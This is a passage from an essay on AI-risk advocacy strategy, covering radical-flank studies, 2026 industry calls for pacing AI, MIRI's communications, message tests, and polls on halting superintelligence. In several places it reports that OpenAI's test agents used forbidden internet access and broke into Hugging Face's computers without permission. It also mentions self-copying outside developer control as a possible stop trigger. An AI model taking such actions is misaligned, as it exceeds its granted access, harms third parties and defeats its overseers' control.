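British research on Just Stop Oil, another disruptive climate group, is a little more encouraging. In *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after the group blocked the M25 motorway, and reported increased support for more moderate groups along with some signs of polarisation. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that the group's three-year campaign did not turn the public or policymakers against climate policy. The campaign may have harmed support for the climate movement and encouraged tougher treatment of protesters, but the evidence on both was unclear. So a group can become unpopular without turning people against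 its cause. However, much of the coverage was about the disruption, and newspapers filed almost as many of the stories under tennis as under climate change.

Sympathy for the cause also affects how people react to tactics. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, had 485 people read a fake article about a protest at a British university and 455 read one about an American campaign against fracking. A radical group increased support for moderates in the British case. In the American case it reduced support for the radicals without increasing support for moderates, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

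These findings are hard to apply to AI with confidence. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where people can tell radicals from moderates. Few members of the public could explain how PauseAI differs from MIRI. The studies also measured reactions to protests over days, weeks or at most a few years. MIRI wants to change what officials consider possible, which might take longer and depend on a few hundred people. The evidence gives little support for using a radical demand to help moderates, but it doesn't rule out that this sometimes works.

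### The calls for pacing in 2026

In the most successful small request so far, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. They published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

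The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asked for very little, not even a pause. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the companies were already having trouble with regulators. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay part of the GPT-5.6 release. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supported the request but would have asked for somewhat more.

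Two days later, Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that momentum for a pause or for pacing had reached "a historic tipping point". In September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. According to Mint, he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he expected progress to remain rapid. The news agency ANI reported that his essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and international cooperation. Altman and Musk agreed with him.

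Senator Bernie Sanders called this a start but not enough. According to Mint, he compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who has to brake, not just slow down a little. He urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would temporarily halt advanced AI development and prevent superintelligence. Miotti went further, arguing that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. In the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

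Pacing could help, so "nothing" is too strong. In the earlier example, alignment research needs 30 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If companies halved their pace, dangerous AI would be 20 years away, which still wouldn't be enough time. But if the research needed only 15 years, halving the pace would allow enough time to finish it. Miotti is right that pacing includes no promise to stop if the research isn't finished, which is a serious weakness for anyone who thinks alignment will take decades. Pacing also depends on competing companies slowing down voluntarily, unless governments enforce it.

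Politicians could use pacing as a reason not to consider a halt, since the people who know the technology best have asked for something milder. But so far the executives' appeal seems to have helped the case for a halt at least as much as it has hurt it. Sanders used it to argue for stronger measures, and the executives' warnings are hard to dismiss as the views of outsiders. Years of louder demands may also have helped make pacing look moderate. But the letter came out days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that incident probably changed more minds than anyone's choice of demand.

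Politics is slow, which is a reason to prepare a large request early. In another essay from 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in The Lord of the Rings. If a treaty takes years to negotiate, advocates who wait until a halt is popular may start too late. But the delay is also a reason to pursue smaller steps, because a law that is possible now could take effect years before any treaty.

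### The off switch as common ground

MIRI's off switch is close to what the July signatories requested, because pacing would require many of the same capabilities. Governments would have to know where the large chip clusters are and what developers are training on them, and somebody would need the authority to order a change.

An off switch could enforce a halt, serve as insurance, or hold companies to an agreed pace. It also lets governments wait for better evidence before deciding whether to halt.

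Suppose governments have a 20 per cent chance of building an off switch and, once they have it, a 10 per cent chance of using it in time. The chance of a halt is then 2 per cent, the same as for the direct campaign. The off switch is the better demand if advocates can raise either chance. They would have to keep campaigning after it was built, though, because it reduces the risk very little if nobody uses it.

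A switch that could stop everyone is also a larger request than it sounds, because it would need the chip registers, inspections and factory controls in MIRI's draft treaty, and China would have to accept them too. Governments could begin with registers of their own largest data centres and national emergency powers, but other countries would remain free to continue. A government might also misuse the switch against a company it disliked, so courts would need some power to review its decisions.

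Knowing when to order a stop may be the hardest part. One of OpenAI's teams noticed its agents' forbidden internet access in late May, but the company still didn't prevent the attack in July. Officials would usually know less than the developer, and companies would object to any interruption. Officials could agree in advance on events that would trigger a stop, such as an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control. The red lines would be useful here, because a government with a prepared response would have less to argue about in an emergency.

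### Different organisations, different requests

Not every organisation has to make the same demand. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that lasting movements need people in four roles:

| Role | Main job | Who fills it in AI, according to da Rui and Fournes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understands the problem and makes it normal to worry about it | Experts such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell; science communicators |
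| Change Agent | Organises worried people into a group that politicians can see | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs politicians and drafts laws | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

They present this as a rule of thumb, and it fits the practical differences between organisations fairly well. Company employees could sign the July letter without asking their employer to close, while MIRI can call for a halt because it sells no AI. MIRI leaves protests to others because it doesn't think it would be good at them. But it isn't a typical reformer, since it drafts treaties as an insider would and speaks more bluntly than many protesters.

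A division of labour also exposes each group to the mistakes of the others. In 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from an activist whom some accounts linked to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. PauseAI refuses to work with anyone it expects to encourage violence, and says it would publicly cut ties at once if a violent group attached itself to the movement. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues suggest this is also good strategy, because moderates may benefit more from the contrast with radicals if they keep their distance.

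British campaigners against slavery combined public pressure with work in Parliament, and they started with the smaller demand. In 1787 they formed a committee to abolish the slave trade, which Parliament banned 20 years later. Abolishing slavery itself took another three decades. Their success shows that a first step can lead to the full demand, but the process took half a century, which is too long for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

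Dividing the work also doesn't resolve MIRI's complaint about people who privately want a halt and publicly ask for less. A politician who hears only "proceed with caution" may conclude that experts see no need to stop, and may feel misled after learning that some do. Someone who thinks a halt would be best but can't happen could say so in one sentence that also names the smaller step they are working on. Saying this would lose them some allies, which CeSIA also feared when it left out the word "extinction".

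Joint statements can stay narrow as long as the people who sign them speak freely elsewhere. Bengio, for example, signed the call for red lines, which did not mention extinction, and presented it to the UN Security Council. The following month he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

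## What should advocates say, and to whom?

Advocates who have chosen a demand still need to decide whom to persuade and how to do it without misleading them. MIRI is a useful example because it published its communications plan in 2024 and has since reported on its progress.

### MIRI's plan

MIRI mainly tries to reach policymakers and their staff, because they can pass the laws it wants. Many of them lack the technical background to check its claims, so it also tries to reach the people they ask for advice. It is most hopeful about advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with national security experience. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and doesn't think it has to. MIRI may be too optimistic in thinking it can succeed without that majority, since an official who finds its case alarming will probably ask an AI expert whether it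 is true.

MIRI also addresses the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. Finally, it wants to keep talking to very technical readers. They are its strongest supporters, and it relies on them to find mistakes in its arguments.

Most of the material is introductory. MIRI distinguishes between "rock" content, which is lasting material such as books and its website, and "wave" content, which responds to the news and includes interviews and social media posts. Someone might hear about MIRI on a talk show, read its book, and then subscribe to its newsletter. Mapping this route helps MIRI see where it loses people. It decided to produce "rock" content first because that stays useful for years.

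The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares was the largest part of this work. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with the authors have had millions of views. MIRI says producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

MIRI has chosen not to organise protests or build frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. It thinks nobody can demonstrate the abilities it fears most until it is too late, though it supports other people who demonstrate less dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's time and energy were already limiting MIRI's work, so it looked for other spokespeople instead of promoting him further. They were hard to find, but by 2026 Soares and Bourgon were making many of the public appearances.

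For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people present its existing material to their own audiences. Its impression was that people take the danger more seriously when they hear about it through channels they already trust. But MIRI has less control over what its allies say. Someone making a ten-minute video may leave out the conditions and uncertainties that make a claim accurate.

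### How would MIRI learn what officials find unconvincing?

In its 2024 plan, MIRI explained how it would reach officials, but not how it would learn which of its arguments they reject. MIRI asked supporters to report what happened when they shared its material, but most share it with friends and family.

MIRI's staff disagreed about how to address its audiences. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, senior staff knew how technically minded people tend to misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while newer writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring 2024 the communications manager, Gretta Duleba, thought this was a major obstacle to finishing anything. MIRI then tried some quick message tests, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Staff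 also took advice from policy insiders in Washington. In late 2025 MIRI planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

Officials are harder to study than most audiences. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but members who thought it was nonsense had less reason to get in touch.

An official's main objection may also have nothing to do with AI. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a first meeting where a politician's assistant said that frontier AI wasn't the politician's responsibility and that no constituent had ever raised it. A better explanation of alignment would not have answered either point. Advocates could end each meeting by asking what would have to change before the official could act, and record the answers. An outside researcher who promised anonymity would probably get franker answers.

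### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news items about existential risk (the risk that AI permanently ends or ruins humanity's future), others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one style, so that they differed only in topic.

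These are the changes among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
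| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| How serious immediate harms would be | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| How likely immediate harms are | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

The effects are small. An increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7 per cent of the scale's range. One result, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, suggests distraction, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. So extinction stories probably don't make people care less about present harms, at least at first. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effects may have faded within days.

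Governments could still be distracted even if individuals are not. A parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has no time left for biased hiring software, even if its members care about both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

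But it would be difficult to show that extinction warnings caused such a shift. In one version of the criticism, the warnings increase hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success increased investment, which in turn made people more worried about extinction.

### Which messages make people act?

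People can worry about something without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to argue for a change in campaigning.

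They think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. They discuss one apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They say this was because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, AI catastrophe may become easier to talk about after people have seen something similar on a smaller scale.

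Social Change Lab ran a larger randomised experiment in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The lab scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

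A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the results to the most effective message. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved only a seventh as many people to act as the message about environmental damage did. The two studies' results differ on the message about jobs, which did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' study but much less well in Britain. The only result they share is that extinction does badly with the general public.

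Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 to fund experiments of this kind in its proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on the project-funding site Manifund. The lab's recent funders included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The climate funding is a reason to look carefully at a result that puts environmental damage first, but the lab registered its plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

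Advocates may not have to choose a single message. The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with possible catastrophes. The break-in may be the kind of smaller example that Trippenbach and colleagues thought was missing. But focus groups are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, and these began within two weeks of OpenAI tracing the attack to its own agents.

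The story also built support for safety guardrails, a much weaker measure than a halt. In a June poll, voters already preferred required safeguards to a ban (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Similarly, the British participants signed a petition for regulation. A message about water use might be the best way to get a law on water use without making a treaty on training any more likely.

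These tests also don't show what persuades officials, who can ask questions and may listen for an hour. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that ControlAI used warnings about extinction to win public support from more than 100 British parliamentarians. So advocates could reasonably discuss extinction at length with officials and start with something more familiar when they talk to the public.

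The tests also provide little evidence about national security arguments, which may matter most to the advisers MIRI hopes to reach, or about who should deliver a message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on elections since the 1940s that found respected people in voters' communities influenced them more than the mass media did. This fits MIRI's decision to support other people's channels, but the research is about choosing candidates, which is different from supporting a treaty.

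Researchers could test messengers directly by showing people the same text under the name of a general, an AI scientist, a local doctor or MIRI. If about half of readers would sign a petition, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per messenger to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Social Change Lab proposed a study of about 1,600 people in eight groups of 200, which could reliably have detected only differences of about 14 points or more.

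### The survey at Harvard

Conversation might change more minds than headlines do. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Soares surveyed an audience before and after Soares spoke there about the book in March, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. MIRI cited the survey in its June update as evidence that the talk had "made waves".

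It is weak evidence. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large steps. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people in the main analysis didn't change their answer. The people surveyed had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

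About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the analysis. Forty of those missing answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. The study had no comparison group, and people answered the second survey right after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure, among other limits. The survey also had no question about whether people supported a halt.

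Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits MIRI's expectation that most experts will be hard to convince, but two changed answers are very weak evidence.

### How certain should advocates sound?

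MIRI's leaders think disaster is close to certain if AI development continues, and they say so. One reader of MIRI's posts thought this claim was the least credible part of their case and the worst one to emphasise. The reader worried that opponents could mock it as arrogance or deliberate exaggeration, and that the public might then dismiss the simpler point that nobody should build something smarter than people without knowing it is safe. The reader wanted MIRI to say that expert opinion is split, and thought a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying was alarming enough.

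A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that it would be dishonest for people who feel certain to say they are unsure. MIRI speaks for itself and doesn't claim to represent scientists in general. The employee also suspected that officials were tired of hearing what "the science says". The reader answered that accurately reporting other people's opinions is just as honest.

They are both right, and an advocate can do both. For example, MIRI could say that its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively, and add that the median answer from AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and assumed nothing about how governments would respond. But an official who hears only one will get a misleading picture of the debate.

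Near-certainty also adds less to the case for a halt than it seems to. On the earlier calculation for people now alive, a 20-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 41, so an official who accepts 50 per cent already has a strong reason to consider one. The reader conceded, though, that some people would hear "50 per cent" and want to take the gamble. An advocate who says "50 per cent" also still has to show that a halt is better than milder measures.

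Advocates should be just as careful about what they predict. Another reader agreed that a misaligned superintelligence might take over, but put the chance that it would then kill practically everyone at only 25 to 50 per cent. Someone who mainly fears that people will permanently lose control can say so without defending the claim that everyone will die.

### Should the case rest on alignment being hard?

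Advocates often explain the danger by saying that alignment is hard, but then every better-behaved model looks like evidence against them. One critic of MIRI recalled its old thought experiments about magical servants that carry out wishes with disastrous results, and pointed out that language models mostly do what people ask. The public might draw a similar conclusion from Chen and colleagues' study, in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour using few resources.

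MIRI can repeat that good behaviour in tests proves little, but people who hear this for the first time after a good result will think it is an excuse.

A MIRI employee suggested a premise that is easier to defend, which is that even if alignment is fairly easy, the outcome could be disastrous if companies build superintelligence before anyone has solved it. The argument fails only if alignment happens by default or somebody solves it in time. Advocates could therefore say that alignment is unfinished, which remains true even if research makes progress without solving it.

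This premise supports a weaker conclusion, though. The reader who wanted MIRI to sound less certain replied that it is very hard to compare the speeds of alignment research and AI development, and that companies will probably take alignment more seriously once they have a plainly dangerous system. Someone who wants a halt that could last decades still has to argue that alignment is hard, or give another reason for waiting that long.

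Advocates can protect their credibility by saying in advance what they expect. For example, they might predict that next year's models will be more polite and more reliable in everyday use, and explain why this wouldn't show what a much more capable system would do. They should also say what would change their minds, such as a method that lets researchers read a model's aims from its internal workings and correctly predict how it will behave in new situations.

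The same applies to incidents. If advocates present the Hugging Face break-in as proof that nobody can control AI, a year without another break-in will seem to prove them wrong.

### Joining forces with people who have other complaints

Far more people campaign against data centres than against superintelligence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states blocked or delayed $130 billion of data centre construction in the first three months of 2026. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a single data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures.

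In the essay, a technology founder argues that narrow campaigns can lead to broad laws. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. His campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers many other dangers and which regulators can extend. The founder hopes that laws on children or jobs will similarly create testing, incident reports and independent oversight that governments can later use for frontier AI, but calls this the least proven part of the argument.

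*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* adds that people should generally doubt claims that one concern about AI drives out another. MIRI now acts on a similar idea. Its daily news service, AI StopWatch, also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, because MIRI hopes readers who come for these subjects will become interested in the long-term risks.

The main danger is that allies want different things. A company can satisfy the neighbours of a data centre by paying for new power lines, using less water or building somewhere else, and still train the same model. ControlAI stays out of campaigns for data centre moratoriums for similar reasons.

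This is already a practical problem for PauseAI. One of its organisers in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. Suppose a group that talks only about extinction would have 1,000 members, and a group that welcomes every complaint would have 4,000. If half of the larger group care mainly about extinction, it would still have 2,000 members, twice as many as the smaller group, even if everyone else left once their own complaints were settled. The larger group loses this advantage if its leaders change their demands to please the other half.

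Sceptics of a public campaign also worry that politicians or companies more skilled than the campaigners will take over the movement and use the public's anger for their own purposes. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government created to protect the public from railway companies, but which those companies may have used to limit competition. AI companies might similarly support strict rules with an exception for their own "safety research". PauseAI's organisers answer that anger about AI is growing anyway, and that a clear demand and well-informed members make that anger harder to misuse.

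The Australian group tries to keep extinction at the centre of everything it says to politicians and journalists. If someone brings up data centres, it sticks to the facts and then returns to extinction. A reader said this was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in the UK.

That seems a reasonable way to run a coalition, as long as new members know what the group will ask for in their name. Advocates also shouldn't count a signature against a data centre as support for a halt. An official who learns that half of a group's members joined for another reason will have less trust in the supporter numbers it reports next.

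### Rewriting a vague claim

Consider the sentence "Experts agree that we must pause AI before it's too late." Almost every part of it is unclear or wrong:

| Words | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree" | They disagree widely about both the danger and the remedy |
| "we" | This could mean one company, one country or the whole world |
| "pause" | It gives no length and no condition for starting again |
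| "AI" | Readers may think they would lose the chatbots they already use |
| "before it's too late" | Nobody knows when that will be |

An advocate could write this to an American official:

> The United States should propose an agreement with China to stop training general-purpose AI more capable than today's until independent experts conclude that developers can control it. Inspectors would check compliance, and existing systems would stay in use. Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent, while MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively. We think the risk justifies a halt, although it would delay medical and economic benefits and inspectors might miss small secret projects. Neither government supports a halt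 today. As a first step, we ask you to require companies to register their largest clusters of AI chips, because inspectors would need to know where those clusters are.

For a general reader, the same advocate could write:

> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without permission. They did limited damage, but AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how to make sure those systems will do what we want. Some experts think a catastrophe is unlikely, and others think it is almost certain. We think the risk is too high. We want the United States, China and other countries to stop building more powerful AI until people know how to control it. You could keep using the AI you have now, but you might wait longer for things like new medicines.

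The general version starts with a real event because message tests suggest people respond better to something that has already happened. It leaves out the percentages and the chip register but keeps the disagreement among experts and the downsides of waiting. The version for officials is longer because they need to know what to do next and which objections to expect from colleagues.

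## Does the public support a halt, and has that moved governments?

In 2026 polls, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down and a majority opposed building superintelligence, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. A halt lies between slowing down and stopping altogether. In September 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither government supports a ban.

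### What the polls asked

In a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Someone who gives that answer may want a worldwide halt or only a slightly stricter law. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people said AI should stop completely when a survey with YouGov gave them that option.

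Another pollster, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, asked voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. As Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

Advocates got their best result from Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, which asked about the AI pause bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported support from 72 per cent of Democrats, 70 per cent of independents and 63 per cent of Republicans. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* had already described a similar majority against superintelligence in 2023, in a poll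 for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. In November the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported an online poll asking whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
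| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligence | 58% oppose |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A pause on advanced AI until rules exist, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
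| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
| Russian Field and Naked Science, 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Whether fears of losing control are justified | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |

Regulation has the broadest public support. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but almost any AI law could serve that goal, from an incident-reporting requirement to a halt.

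Support for a pause is harder to measure because Data for Progress combined a pause and a ban in one question. A voter who liked only the pause might have said yes to the combination, so the 68 per cent figure doesn't measure support for either alone. The pause in the question would also end once safety rules existed, which could be long before anyone solves alignment.

Bryson Gillette came closest to measuring support for a prohibition. But respondents can oppose what companies are doing without wanting a law that sends people to prison for it, and some may not mind if a government builds superintelligence instead. The AI Policy Institute found in June that voters who had to choose between required safeguards and a ban preferred the safeguards.

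The Russian poll measured worry and included no questions about policy. Russians over 60 were more likely than those under 30 to call the fears justified (68 per cent against 49 per cent). In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

### What happens when the question mentions China?

CBS News explains its result partly by rivalry with China. Most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. They also expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Those beliefs are a problem for advocates of a halt, even though the people who rejected stopping AI "completely" may have been thinking of the chatbots they already use, which a halt would not take away.

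AP-NORC asked about China differently and found less enthusiasm. Slightly fewer than half of Americans said that competing with China should be a highly important goal of government AI policy. A person could give both answers if they wanted to stay ahead of China but cared more about jobs and human control.

In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, a majority rejected the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does, in each of the five ways the poll phrased it. This may not hold today, because fewer people had used advanced AI then, and the sponsor's own view on the question may have influenced the result.

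None of these results shows how many supporters of a ban would change their minds after hearing about China, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. To find out, a pollster would have to divide one sample at random and give each group a different version of the same proposal. In one version China would carry on, in another China would also stop and admit inspectors, and in a third new medicines would arrive later. The version with inspectors matters most, since it describes what MIRI and PauseAI want.

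Polls on nuclear weapons suggest that public support for an AI halt might fall if people thought other countries could cheat. In the early 1980s large majorities of Americans supported a mutual freeze on building nuclear weapons, but support fell sharply when pollsters mentioned that the Soviet Union might cheat.

### Do voters care enough to vote on it?

Politicians want to know whether voters will remember the issue at an election. These polls don't measure that, because they don't rank AI against prices, healthcare or immigration. Agreeing with a pollster takes only a few seconds, and a respondent in the AP-NORC poll could call every goal very important.

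The American midterm elections of 3 November give some indirect evidence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that voters decided about 45 local ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. They were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. They cared enough about these side effects of AI to vote on them, but that doesn't mean they would vote for a treaty.

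Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections, but few Americans had said in an earlier AP-NORC poll that either party was better at handling AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to choose a party based on it. Politicians seem to expect that to change, since several possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Maryland governor Wes Moore, published AI plans in September.

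British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in November that AI had become a prominent issue with "unbelievable" speed since he took office in July. This is one politician's impression, but it matters because he is responsible for the government's response.

### Does public opinion change policy?

PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes say one of the strongest objections to their work is that public opinion has little influence on decisions such as whether to halt AI development. On this view, AI policy is technical, a few officials and companies make most of the decisions, and national security often overrides what voters want, so advocates would do better to spend their time with the officials.

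They reply that the objection confuses scattered opinion with organised opinion. A politician can privately agree with a briefing and still do nothing, like the member of the European Parliament who asked them for more public support. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares such politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does keeps their clients, but one who loses money alone is ruined. Similarly, a politician can voice a worry more safely when many people visibly share it.

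They concede that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement demanding it, but few companies stood to make money from cloning people. They think the pressure to continue with AI is so strong that only organised voters can counter it.

Research on American politics supports parts of both positions. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in public opinion since the 1930s. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often after large shifts. But politicians sometimes lead opinion, so this doesn't prove that voters caused the changes.

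*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Page and Martin Gilens, is much less encouraging. They compared 1,779 proposed policies with what Americans wanted and found that, after accounting for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups, the average citizen's preference made almost no difference. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. Critics point out that rich and average Americans usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate.

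Public attention may explain some of the disagreement. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that companies usually get their way on technical questions that few voters follow, and lose much of this advantage once an issue becomes prominent. If he is right, advocates gain more by getting people who already agree with them to care about AI than by raising support from 60 to 70 per cent. This fits PauseAI's argument well, but a movement whose largest protest drew 300 people is still far from making AI a prominent issue.

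Even a huge movement may not get what it asks for. About a million people demonstrated in New York for the nuclear freeze in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting it the following year. The Senate rejected the idea, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. He signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and historians still argue about how much the movement contributed to the treaty.

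### The book's readers in Congress

MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well but divided reviewers. It influenced a bill by Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, that would promote research into catastrophic risks from AI. His office's press release cites the book's title as a summary of the danger and says he developed the bill in consultation with its co-author Nate Soares. But Sherman didn't think the book's main demand, a halt to frontier AI development, was realistic. The same release says the six-month pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 didn't happen, "nor is any future pause likely".

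### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI started with private briefings. According to California Insider, more than 100 British legislators supported its campaign by December 2025, including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary. Recruiting them took about a year. Also in December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged the Labour government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked ministers to recognise an extinction threat and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

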